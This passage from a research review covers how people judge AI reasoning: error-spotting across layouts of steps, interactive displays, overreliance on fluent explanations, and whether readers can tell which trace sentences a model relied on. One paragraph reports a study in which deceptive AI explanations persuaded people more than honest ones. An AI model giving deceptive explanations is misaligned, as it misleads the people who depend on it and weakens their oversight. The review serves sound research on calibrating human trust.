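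Some participants already worked this way. Thirty-eight people in the full-trace group and 54 in the summary group said they formed their own answer and then checked it against the model's. One said they kept their own answer when it differed from the model's and the model's reasoning did not persuade them. But these people chose this approach, so they may have been more careful reasoners to begin with. The study did not test the prompt itself. The button was meant to encourage the same habit, but only about a fifth of the people who had it described working this way.

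*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing the AI's decision among the strategies researchers have studied for reducing overreliance. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them the AI's answer, then an explanation, and let them change their own answer each time.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
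|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Everyone answered before seeing the explanation, but it still raised their confidence without changing their accuracy, which is the effect that worries Fernandes and colleagues. The experiment can't show whether the effect would have been larger if people had not answered first.

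It does suggest a possible drawback. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. Sticking with a first answer helps when it is right, but nearly two thirds were wrong, and the screen showed participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

These participants gave an answer and a confidence rating without giving their reasons. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that having to explain exposes gaps in understanding, so asking for reasons might work better. But Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Explaining may therefore make people doubt themselves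 generally without showing them where their particular mistake is.

Doubting every answer equally would still improve some measures. If Ana lowered her confidence by 20 points on every question, her average confidence would match her accuracy and her Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.21. She would be no better at picking out the four wrong answers, because the gap between her confidence in right and wrong answers would not change. To test the proposal fairly, researchers would give everyone the same model and the same trace, ask half to write down their reasoning first, and check whether that gap widens and whether test scores rise.

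The researchers would also have to look at what people wrote, because people don't reliably report how carefully they think. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than the others.

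## Finding a planted error in different layouts of the steps

Lim and colleagues planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning and tested whether readers could find them in six different layouts. Fernandes and colleagues had recorded whether people reached the right answer, but not whether those who went wrong had missed a particular bad step. Lim's readers found the mistake most often in plain steps, and much less often in steps that followed a plan. Diagrams and interactive displays helped readers in other studies, so the kind of structure and what readers are trying to do with it both seem to matter.

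### One problem in six layouts

The instructions for one of the six layouts include a small example: Elsa has 5 apples, and Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa. How many do they have together? The solution would look roughly like this in each layout:

| Layout | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12 |
| Plain steps | Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples. Together they have 5 + 7 = 12. |
| Majority vote | Plain steps, with a note that all five of the model's attempts ended in 12 |
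| Plan, then solution | Plan: work out Anna's apples, then add Elsa's. Solution: 5 + 2 = 7, and 7 + 5 = 12. |
| Subquestions | How many apples does Anna have? 5 + 2 = 7. How many do they have together? 5 + 7 = 12. |
| Template | When one amount depends on another, work it out first and then add. Here that amount is Anna's: 5 + 2 = 7. The total is 5 + 7 = 12. |

GPT-5 wrote these steps because the researchers asked for them. They are not its hidden reasoning trace.

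The problems came from collections of school arithmetic, factual questions that draw on several passages, and logic puzzles. Of 140 problems, Lim and colleagues kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six layouts, and planted errors in nine of them. Some errors were wrong calculations, such as 5 + 2 = 8, and others were wrong premises, which contradict the problem or an earlier step, such as a claim that Anna has 2 fewer apples than Elsa. The researchers checked by hand that each altered solution contained exactly one error.

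Each of the 50 participants saw one of these problems in all six layouts, in random order. Only some versions contained errors. For each version, participants picked the faulty step, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

### Noticing an error and locating it

| Layout | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose this layout as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
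| Direct answer | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 22% |
| Majority vote | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 26% |
| Subquestions | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 22% |
| Template | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 14% |

Participants nearly always noticed when something was wrong, answering "no error" for fewer than one in ten of the faulty solutions in every layout. The layouts differed in how often people pointed to the right step. The percentages for locating the error exclude anyone who did not name a step, but including them changes little. With them included, 21 of 24 people located the error in plain steps and 12 of 24 in a plan with a solution.

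One possible reason is that a plan describes each operation before the solution carries it out, so a single mistake can show up twice. If the plan for the apples says to subtract 2, the solution will calculate 5 − 2 = 3, and both lines will look wrong. A reader who points to the calculation has found the mistake, but would get no credit if the researchers had planted it in the plan. Subquestions also add structure, but they put each question next to its answer, and readers did nearly as well with them as with plain steps. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the errors in the plan layout were clearly hard to describe. None of the twelve people who located the error chose the correct error type, compared with 10 of 21 with plain steps.

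The high rates of noticing are probably weak evidence about the layouts. Participants noticed 25 of 26 errors in direct answers, which show hardly any reasoning. They may have solved the problem themselves or compared versions, since anyone who read the number 12 in one layout and then 13 in another had reason to suspect an error.

The difference in false alarms between plain steps and a plan comes down to three people, so it could easily be chance. The difference in locating the error is much harder to attribute to chance, and the uneven planting of errors does not explain it either. In the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in the subquestion and template layouts, which were easier to alter cleanly. Results for locating errors in those two layouts therefore include a kind of problem that results for the other four do not, but plain steps and plans are both among the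 four and had errors in the same kinds of problem. If about a third of the participants had factual questions, as the balanced assignment implies, these supplied roughly 17 of the 26 correct solutions shown as plain steps and 17 of the 26 shown with a plan, so the false-alarm rates are weak evidence about arithmetic.

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer layouts with planning and decomposition, but the preference is weak. Thirteen people chose the plan as most helpful overall, eleven chose plain steps, and eleven chose subquestions. The plan, subquestion and template layouts together received 31 of the 50 votes, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Participants also rated plain steps the easiest to understand. When asked which layout best helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 people chose subquestions, the most for any layout. Lim and colleagues point out that subquestions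 caused the most false alarms, but readers located 19 of 21 errors with them, which largely supports those 16 people's choice.

The solutions also averaged only 3.8 steps. A reader can keep four steps in mind without a plan, so including a plan mostly gives them more to read. The result may not apply to a reasoning trace of several thousand words, where readers can easily lose track of what the model is doing.

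### Agreeing on the key step

For another problem, participants picked the step that led most directly to the answer or mattered most for producing it. Lim and colleagues had no answer key for this question, because it is hard to define a single correct choice, so they measured how far participants agreed. Their measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

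Alpha equals 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for a plan, 0.19 for subquestions and 0.11 for a template. The highest value, for the majority vote, was only 0.37. If two people choosing at random would disagree 75% of the time, an alpha of 0.30 means that they actually disagreed 52.5% of the time.

This agreement is weak, but it doesn't show that participants failed to understand. In the apples problem, one reader might choose 5 + 7 = 12 because it gives the answer. Another might choose 5 + 2 = 7 because it is the only step that requires interpreting "2 more than". Both understand the solution, and the question allows either choice, since the most important step need not be the one that leads most directly to the answer.

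People can also agree without understanding. For example, everyone might pick the last step because it contains the answer. The researchers also counted "none" and "not sure" as choices, so a group in which everyone chose "not sure" would agree perfectly. This may be why agreement on a related question, about which step introduced a supporting fact, was highest (0.48) for the direct answer, which gave people the least to choose from.

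A question about where the reasoning changed direction has a similar problem. Participants named such a step in 48% of direct answers, where there should have been little to find, compared with 60% of solutions with a plan and 64% of those with a template. The higher rates therefore don't establish that those layouts made the change visible. To measure understanding, the researchers could have asked what the total would be if Anna had twice as many apples as Elsa. Anyone who understood the solution would change the first calculation to 5 × 2 and keep the addition.

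### Interactive displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that structure helped readers locate errors. They gave 125 American undergraduates solutions to school arithmetic problems of four to seven steps. One group read plain text. The other three used interactive displays, which for the apples problem would work roughly as follows:

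- **Interactive steps** appear one at a time as the reader presses a button.
- **Interactive code** turns each step into a line such as `anna = elsa + 2`, and shows the current value of each variable.
- **An interactive graph** puts 5, 7 and 12 in boxes, with arrows for the additions that connect them.

All three displays also kept the problem in view, listed its key numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Each student judged ten solutions and picked out the faulty step in any they thought were wrong.

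| | Plain text | Interactive steps | Interactive code | Interactive graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Located the error | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would score 90% in the first row, better than any group did. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring the students. But with only one correct solution per student, the study can't show whether a display made people too suspicious. Locating the error is a better measure, because a student who calls everything wrong still has to find the step with the error.

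Whether the displays made the students faster is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues give the same test statistic, 13.12, for accuracy, error localisation and time. Three different measures would almost never produce the same statistic, so at least two of these figures are probably misprints. The paper's separate comparisons with plain text support an advantage for all three displays in accuracy and localisation, but not in speed.

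We can't tell from the study which part of the displays helped. The three displays did not differ significantly from one another, which suggests that the features they shared accounted for much of the benefit. If a solution says that Elsa has 6 apples, a reader who sees "Elsa: 5" beside it in the same colour can spot the mistake without searching the problem again. A static page with a list of numbers might have helped almost as much, but the researchers did not test one.

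Students rated how well each format helped them understand the solution, and the graph scored highest, but the study didn't test their comprehension. The students were undergraduates checking school arithmetic, so most could presumably have solved the problems unaided.

*ReTrace* did ask questions about comprehension, and used real reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and summarized each phase. Readers could open a phase to see its parts and then the original text. There were two displays, one showing the phases as boxes that filled the screen and the other as a timeline. Each of the 18 participants used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

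One problem was to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72, but about 65% of the steps in the trace were for checking and refining the solution. For a question about dates in a medieval war, the share was 88%. One participant remarked that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase, which is hard to notice in unbroken text.

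People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the displays than with the raw text. The median scores were 1.5 and 1 out of 2, and the scorers didn't know which format each person had used. But the displays contained summaries, so participants could have repeated what they had read. Participants also estimated more accurately how much of the trace consisted of checking, with a typical error of 0.3 percentage points instead of 14.6, but the displays showed that percentage on the screen.

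The displays did not directly show when the model became confident of its answer. Thirteen of the 18 participants identified this correctly using the boxes, eleven using the raw text, and eight using the timeline. The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right, but nearly everyone could already do that from the raw text. Seventeen of the 18 still preferred one of the displays.

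*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a stricter test of comprehension. Eighteen graduate students read twelve attempts by AI models at the same question, shown with a count of votes, as a debate, or as a graph of the steps the attempts shared. The students then had to identify the point most attempts relied on and where the dissenting ones diverged. They got 82% right with the graph, 82% with the votes and 79% with the debate. The graph made no measurable difference, even though the questions were about the relationships a graph shows.

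### Why structure helped only sometimes

Readers clicked through the steps in both *ReTrace* and Zhou and colleagues' study, but only Zhou and colleagues found that readers got better at judging solutions, so interaction alone can't explain the improvement. A more likely reason is that the displays gave different help. Zhou and colleagues put the facts needed to check a step beside that step. *ReTrace* described what the model was doing in each part of the trace, which helps readers find their way around but gives them no new reason to accept or reject a calculation.

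Length probably matters too. Readers of a long trace need to know which parts to read, and dividing it into phases with summaries can help them decide. Lim and colleagues' solutions had only four steps, so there was little for a plan to organise, and it may have made the error harder to locate. None of these studies compared how well people find a planted error in a long trace with and without an overview, so it is unknown whether an overview's benefits extend to finding errors.

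Some systems avoid this difficulty by checking for errors automatically. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes software that checks each step against outside facts and the rules of logic, then shows suspected errors and the steps that depend on them in a diagram. In interviews with 16 participants, the researchers found that it helped people identify faulty steps and their causes. Readers then have to decide whether to believe the warnings. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead let users edit a hierarchy of the topics in the model's reasoning. Their 16 participants could quickly interrupt mistaken reasoning and redirect the model, which is useful when a decision has no single correct answer.

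### The verification account

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them check the answer. Its main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out. To check this, a person would normally have to search the maze, but if the AI also draws the path, they need only follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

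Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science. It can take a very long time to find out whether a map of many countries can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours share one. Once someone supplies a colouring, checking it only requires looking at each border once. An explanation is most useful when it makes a hard-to-find answer easy to check.

Many explanations don't help people verify an AI's answer. An AI might call a film review positive and highlight the praise that influenced it most. The highlights may show the AI's reasons accurately, but the reviewer might go on to say that the film was terrible. For this reason, Fok and Weld think that when people judge a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether it lets them verify the answer. An invented path through a maze is as good as the one the AI used,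 provided it reaches the exit.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit, and in the three that did, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already published. The evidence would be stronger if people who did not know the results had classified them.

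Without independent judgments like these, the account risks being true by definition, since almost any explanation that improves a decision could count as having allowed a check. But some of its predictions could fail. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the path to that exit will not help much, because another exit might be closer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help, but they did not run this experiment.

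### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents. Always accepting its answer earns 40 cents on average, while correcting every mistake earns 50, so checking adds 10 cents per answer. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent, and most people would reasonably skip it.

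Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy.

1. **Harder mazes.** Drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In small mazes, people could easily find the exit themselves.
2. **Harder explanations.** A written path ("left, up, right...") led to more overreliance than a drawn one in the medium and large mazes. It was no better than giving no explanation.
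3. **Obvious mistakes.** When a path crossed a wall and turned blue from that point on, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.
4. **Higher pay.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
5. **The value of an explanation.** People gave up more of their possible pay to have a drawn path in a medium maze than in a small one, and more for a drawn path than for a written one.

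The second experiment is especially relevant to layout because the written and drawn paths contained the same steps. The written path was harder to use because people had to match each word to a position in the maze. The third experiment was small, so its results are only suggestive.

### Testing the accounts against the layouts

Both accounts fit the arithmetic studies fairly well. Lim and colleagues' participants could check a direct answer by doing the sum, so they could notice an error without any steps. They needed steps they could check separately to locate the error, and a plan added text without making any calculation easier to check. Zhou and colleagues' displays made checking easier by putting the relevant numbers next to each step. *ReTrace* also fits. A summary of the model's strategy helps readers describe what the model did, but people could already check the answers from the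 questions alone.

However, these studies can't test whether people choose to check the steps, because the researchers told participants to look for errors. A student who has to name the faulty step can't accept the answer and move on, as a user normally can. The advantage of plain steps might shrink or disappear if people were free to ignore the steps.

Results on law school admission questions are harder for the verification account to explain. Fok and Weld list an earlier experiment on logical reasoning among those where the explanations did not allow verification. Yet Cohen and colleagues' participants, who read GPT-5's explanations of its answers to LSAT questions, got more right than GPT-5 did. Fok and Weld can reply that verifiability is a matter of degree and that these explanations were easier to verify. That may be true, but to test it we would need to judge how checkable an explanation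 is before seeing how well people do with it.

A larger experiment raises a similar problem for the cost-benefit account. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people a model's reasons as ordinary text or as a graph of premises, objections and conclusions. They generated both versions from the same argument, so the comparison is mainly about layout. The graph improved the match between people's trust and the model's correctness on verbal questions, especially hard ones, but worsened it on visual questions.

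Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict the greater benefit on hard questions. But people found the graph more demanding than text on verbal questions, where it helped, and more engaging on visual questions, where it did harm. If extra effort discourages checking, the demanding graph should have led to worse judgments. Perhaps it felt demanding because people were checking more, while the text let them skim. Difficulty ratings combine the effort of using a layout with the amount of checking people choose to do, so researchers would have to measure the two separately to find out.

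Mazes also make checking unusually reliable. Whenever the simulated AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the mistake. A person who follows a valid path to the exit has verified the answer without learning how to solve a maze. Written reasoning may lead to a wrong answer without any step so plainly invalid.

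## Convincing steps that lead to a wrong answer

In several experiments, fluent written explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong. People's average scores can then improve even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

### Explanations compared with passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other readers. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, or a short explanation ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs.

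People with explanations judged 74% of the claims correctly and people with passages 73%, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. Explanations took about one minute per claim and passages two and a half, so explanations look like a bargain. The results change when we separate the claims that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
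|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The overall scores for explanations and passages were level because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. If readers behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. With a model that was right 60% of the time, they would score 66% with explanations and 69% with passages.

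Adding the passages to the explanation didn't reliably help people when ChatGPT was wrong, even though they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. Showing arguments for both sides helped in those cases, but it lowered scores when ChatGPT was right, because ChatGPT could write a good argument for a false claim. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins by stating that he does, when he actually ranks fifth.

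ChatGPT has improved since 2023, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with a newer model. Participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, and about 30% were wrong. People worked faster with three relevant passages than with the full article, and were about as accurate. Explanations also saved time, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors.

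In Si and colleagues' study, the explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict by itself. So people may have gone wrong because they trusted the verdict, whatever reasons came with it.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared how people responded to answers with and without explanations. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta.

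| What people saw | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, though the second increase, taken alone, could be due to chance. Most of the overreliance in this study came from the answer itself, and the explanation added a little.

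Explanations may have a larger effect when they are deliberately deceptive. In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false verdicts persuaded people more when they came with deceptive explanations, which were also more persuasive than honest explanations.

Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but opened none. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the study also led to real pages that were mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links a model provides.

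In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open the evidence with one click, without leaving the page, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People used 36% of the wrong verdicts with no explanation and 39% with an explanation of the verdict, a difference that could easily be chance. Easy access to evidence may have kept the explanations from doing harm, but everyone had that access, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Participants could also choose "do more research" without doing any, which made it easier to decline the AI's verdict.

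People can sometimes catch a mistake without outside evidence because the explanation contradicts itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and with 83.3% when it was consistent.

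A contradiction like this helps because readers can see from the text alone that something is wrong, however well it reads. In all three cases the details were right and the answer was wrong, so a reader could also work out the correct answer. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Si and colleagues also found that when people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx.

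However, Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and there were only three, so the questions they appeared in may have been easier. Even with the contradictions, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer, close to the 73% who did so without an explanation. The contradictions therefore seem mainly to have cancelled the harm that a consistent explanation would have done. A model that made the same mistakes in more consistent prose would give its readers fewer of these clues.

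### Faulty reasons for a right answer

Bad reasoning can also make people doubt a correct answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a model's reasoning and answers to six factual questions. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answered no. The sound version of the reasoning placed Miami in Florida. The faulty version placed it in California but on the Atlantic, and therefore not on the West Coast.

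Each participant saw three sound and three faulty pieces of reasoning. In each set of three, one ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one with a sentence expressing doubt, and one with neither. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a short delay, or when the participant pressed a button.

| Reasoning | Accepted the answer | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
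|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 5.77 |
| Faulty | 86% | 5.47 |
| With a confident sentence | 96% | 5.96 |
| With neither sentence | 91% | 5.59 |
| With a doubtful sentence | 84% | 5.31 |

How the reasoning was presented made no detectable difference. In the Miami example, the answer is right in both versions, so people who accepted it despite the faulty reasoning were not overrelying on the model. If the other questions followed the same pattern, faulty reasoning led people to reject some right answers. Distrusting the model may still be sensible, since one that puts Miami in California could easily get the next question wrong.

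The effect of the added sentence is harder to defend. The researchers attached it equally often to sound and faulty reasoning, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound. It still shifted the rate at which people accepted the answer by 12 points.

### What readers miss when they like the conclusion

Park and colleagues studied reasoning about moral questions, where no calculation can settle the answer. They used 400 scenes, each with an image, a short description, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Each participant saw one scene, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

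An invented scene illustrates the three kinds of fault. A man breaks the lock on a bicycle and rides away. Sound reasoning would mention the broken lock before concluding that he did wrong. The reasoning would have an omission if it left out the broken lock, a contradiction if it stated that he broke the lock and later that he opened it with his key, and an invented detail if it added an owner shouting at him from a window.

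The researchers also varied the verdict, so that it matched the annotators' label for the scene in half the cases and was the opposite in the other half. The table shows how many people reported an error.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict was the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
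| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People agreed much more with verdicts that matched the label. They rated their agreement with the sound ones at 5.86 out of 7, compared with 2.54 for the opposite verdicts. They also missed more faults when the verdict matched, with 45% failing to report a contradiction, compared with 18% when the verdict was the opposite.

When people disagreed with a verdict, they reported more errors in the reasoning behind it, including far more in sound reasoning. There is little sign that disagreement made them better at telling faulty reasoning from sound. They reported an error in contradictory reasoning 51 points more often than in sound reasoning when the verdict matched their own, and 55 points more often when it was the opposite. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 points to 21. Someone who rejects a moral verdict may also reasonably think there must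 be an error somewhere, even in reasoning that the researchers considered sound.

Readers are more likely to miss a fault in the reasoning when they like the conclusion. People who missed a fault rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). People who noticed a fault rated their trust at 1.99.

Omissions were the hardest fault to notice, probably because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to point to. Readers may also assume the writer skipped the step because it was obvious. Omissions were the most common fault, too, when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of it.

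The researchers varied the tone by replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely", or the reverse. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hesitant, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since people reported errors in about 58% of the faulty cases alone. Part of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although the effect of tone was largest for omissions.

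The confident tone in Park and colleagues' study did not change people's agreement or trust, whereas the confident sentence in Sun and colleagues' study raised trust. This may be because Sun and colleagues' participants were told directly how sure the model was, and could compare confident, doubtful and neutral versions shown one after another. Park and colleagues' participants saw only one version and would have had to notice its tone from the wording.

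### Which figure a designer needs

Accuracy and overreliance can rise together, as an invented example shows. A pharmacist asks a model 100 questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model gets 80 right and 20 wrong. She can accept each answer or look it up, which takes ten minutes and always settles the question. She decides well when she accepts a right answer or looks up a wrong one.

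| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 14 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 66 | 78 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 15% (10 of 66) | 16% (14 of 86) |

Explanations raise the pharmacist's accuracy from 66% to 78%, but they also increase her overreliance. She accepts 70% of the model's wrong answers, up from 50%. Her accuracy still improves because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong. In every 100 cases, she makes 16 more good decisions when the model is right and four fewer when it is wrong.

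With explanations, she looks up 14 answers instead of 34, which saves 200 minutes, but she accepts four more wrong answers. This is an improvement only if each additional wrong answer does less harm than 50 more minutes of work would, and a dangerous combination of medicines could do far more harm than that.

When errors can do serious harm, a designer needs to know the share of wrong answers that people accept. Multiplying that share by the model's error rate gives the rate of mistakes that get through, which here is 10 or 14 in every hundred answers. If the model were right 95% of the time and the pharmacist behaved the same way, explanations would still save 20 look-ups per hundred answers but let through only one more mistake. They would then be worthwhile if preventing that mistake mattered less than saving 200 minutes of work.

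The last row of the table is a poor substitute, because it hardly moves while the number of accepted mistakes rises by 40%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* uses this measure, among others, and calls it false trust. Its results for accepting right and wrong answers separately are more useful:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
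| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full trace accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, although the researchers conclude that traces push people towards accepting answers whether or not they are correct. False trust was lower with the full trace (41.9%) than with only the answer (47.3%), because people who saw the trace accepted more of the right answers. People who saw the explanation for and against again overrelied least, as Si and colleagues would have expected. The groups were small, so none of these differences is reliable.

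Explanations can even reduce overreliance. In Cohen and colleagues' study of law school admission questions, people who saw only GPT-5's answers accepted 62.5% of the correct ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Adding GPT-5's explanations raised both figures, although people still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes. Designers can't assume that explanations will help or harm in a new product, so they have to test them there, with enough wrong answers to measure how often people accept a wrong answer.

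Most of these experiments had the model give wrong answers much more often than current models usually do, and people may behave differently when mistakes are rare. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people have less reason to check a model that is nearly always right, so they might accept a larger share of its mistakes.

Designers can't count on users to learn from experience either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant. It always argued for the correct answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant came to persuade them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38%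 of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The pharmacist would also get no feedback on answers she accepted without looking them up, unless a patient came back ill.

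## Whether readers can tell which steps the model used

The pharmacist reads a model's explanation to find out whether two medicines are safe together. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with other work may read it to learn what the answer depended on and whether the model would handle a similar case the same way. For that, they need to know which of the written steps the model used. In a 2025 experiment, 80 people tried to pick out those steps in arithmetic traces and did barely better than chance.

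### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

The researchers defined use by removal. Suppose a model M reads a problem Q and writes the sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. It writes the target sentence *s*ₜ after reading the problem and everything before the target:

*s*ₜ = M(Q, *s*₁, ..., *s*ₜ₋₁).

To test an earlier sentence *s*ᵢ, the researchers deleted it and had the model write the target again:

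*s*′ₜ = M(Q, *s*₁, ..., *s*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ₊₁, ..., *s*ₜ₋₁).

If deleting *s*ᵢ substantially changes the meaning of the target sentence, *s*ᵢ influenced the target. A language model rated the similarity of the original and new sentences from 1 to 10. The researchers also made the model that generated the sentences always choose its most probable token, so that any difference came from the deletion rather than random variation.

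For example, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. How far does he run in a week? Suppose a model writes:

1. Okay, let's see.
2. He runs 3 sprints each time.
3. Each sprint is 60 metres.
4. So he runs 3 × 60 = 180 metres each time.
5. That makes 3 × 180 = 540 metres a week.

Line 5 can serve as the target. If the model writes "That makes 9 sprints a week" instead of line 5 when line 4 is missing, line 4 influenced line 5. If it still writes line 5 when line 1 is missing, line 1 did not influence it. A reader would expect both results, because line 5 uses the 180 from line 4 and nothing from line 1, but only running the model can confirm them.

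Participants answered 50 questions about reasoning traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school problems. Each question highlighted a target and offered four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would begin without the sentence that influenced it. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Participants did no better if they had a scientific background, used AI often or spent longer on a question.

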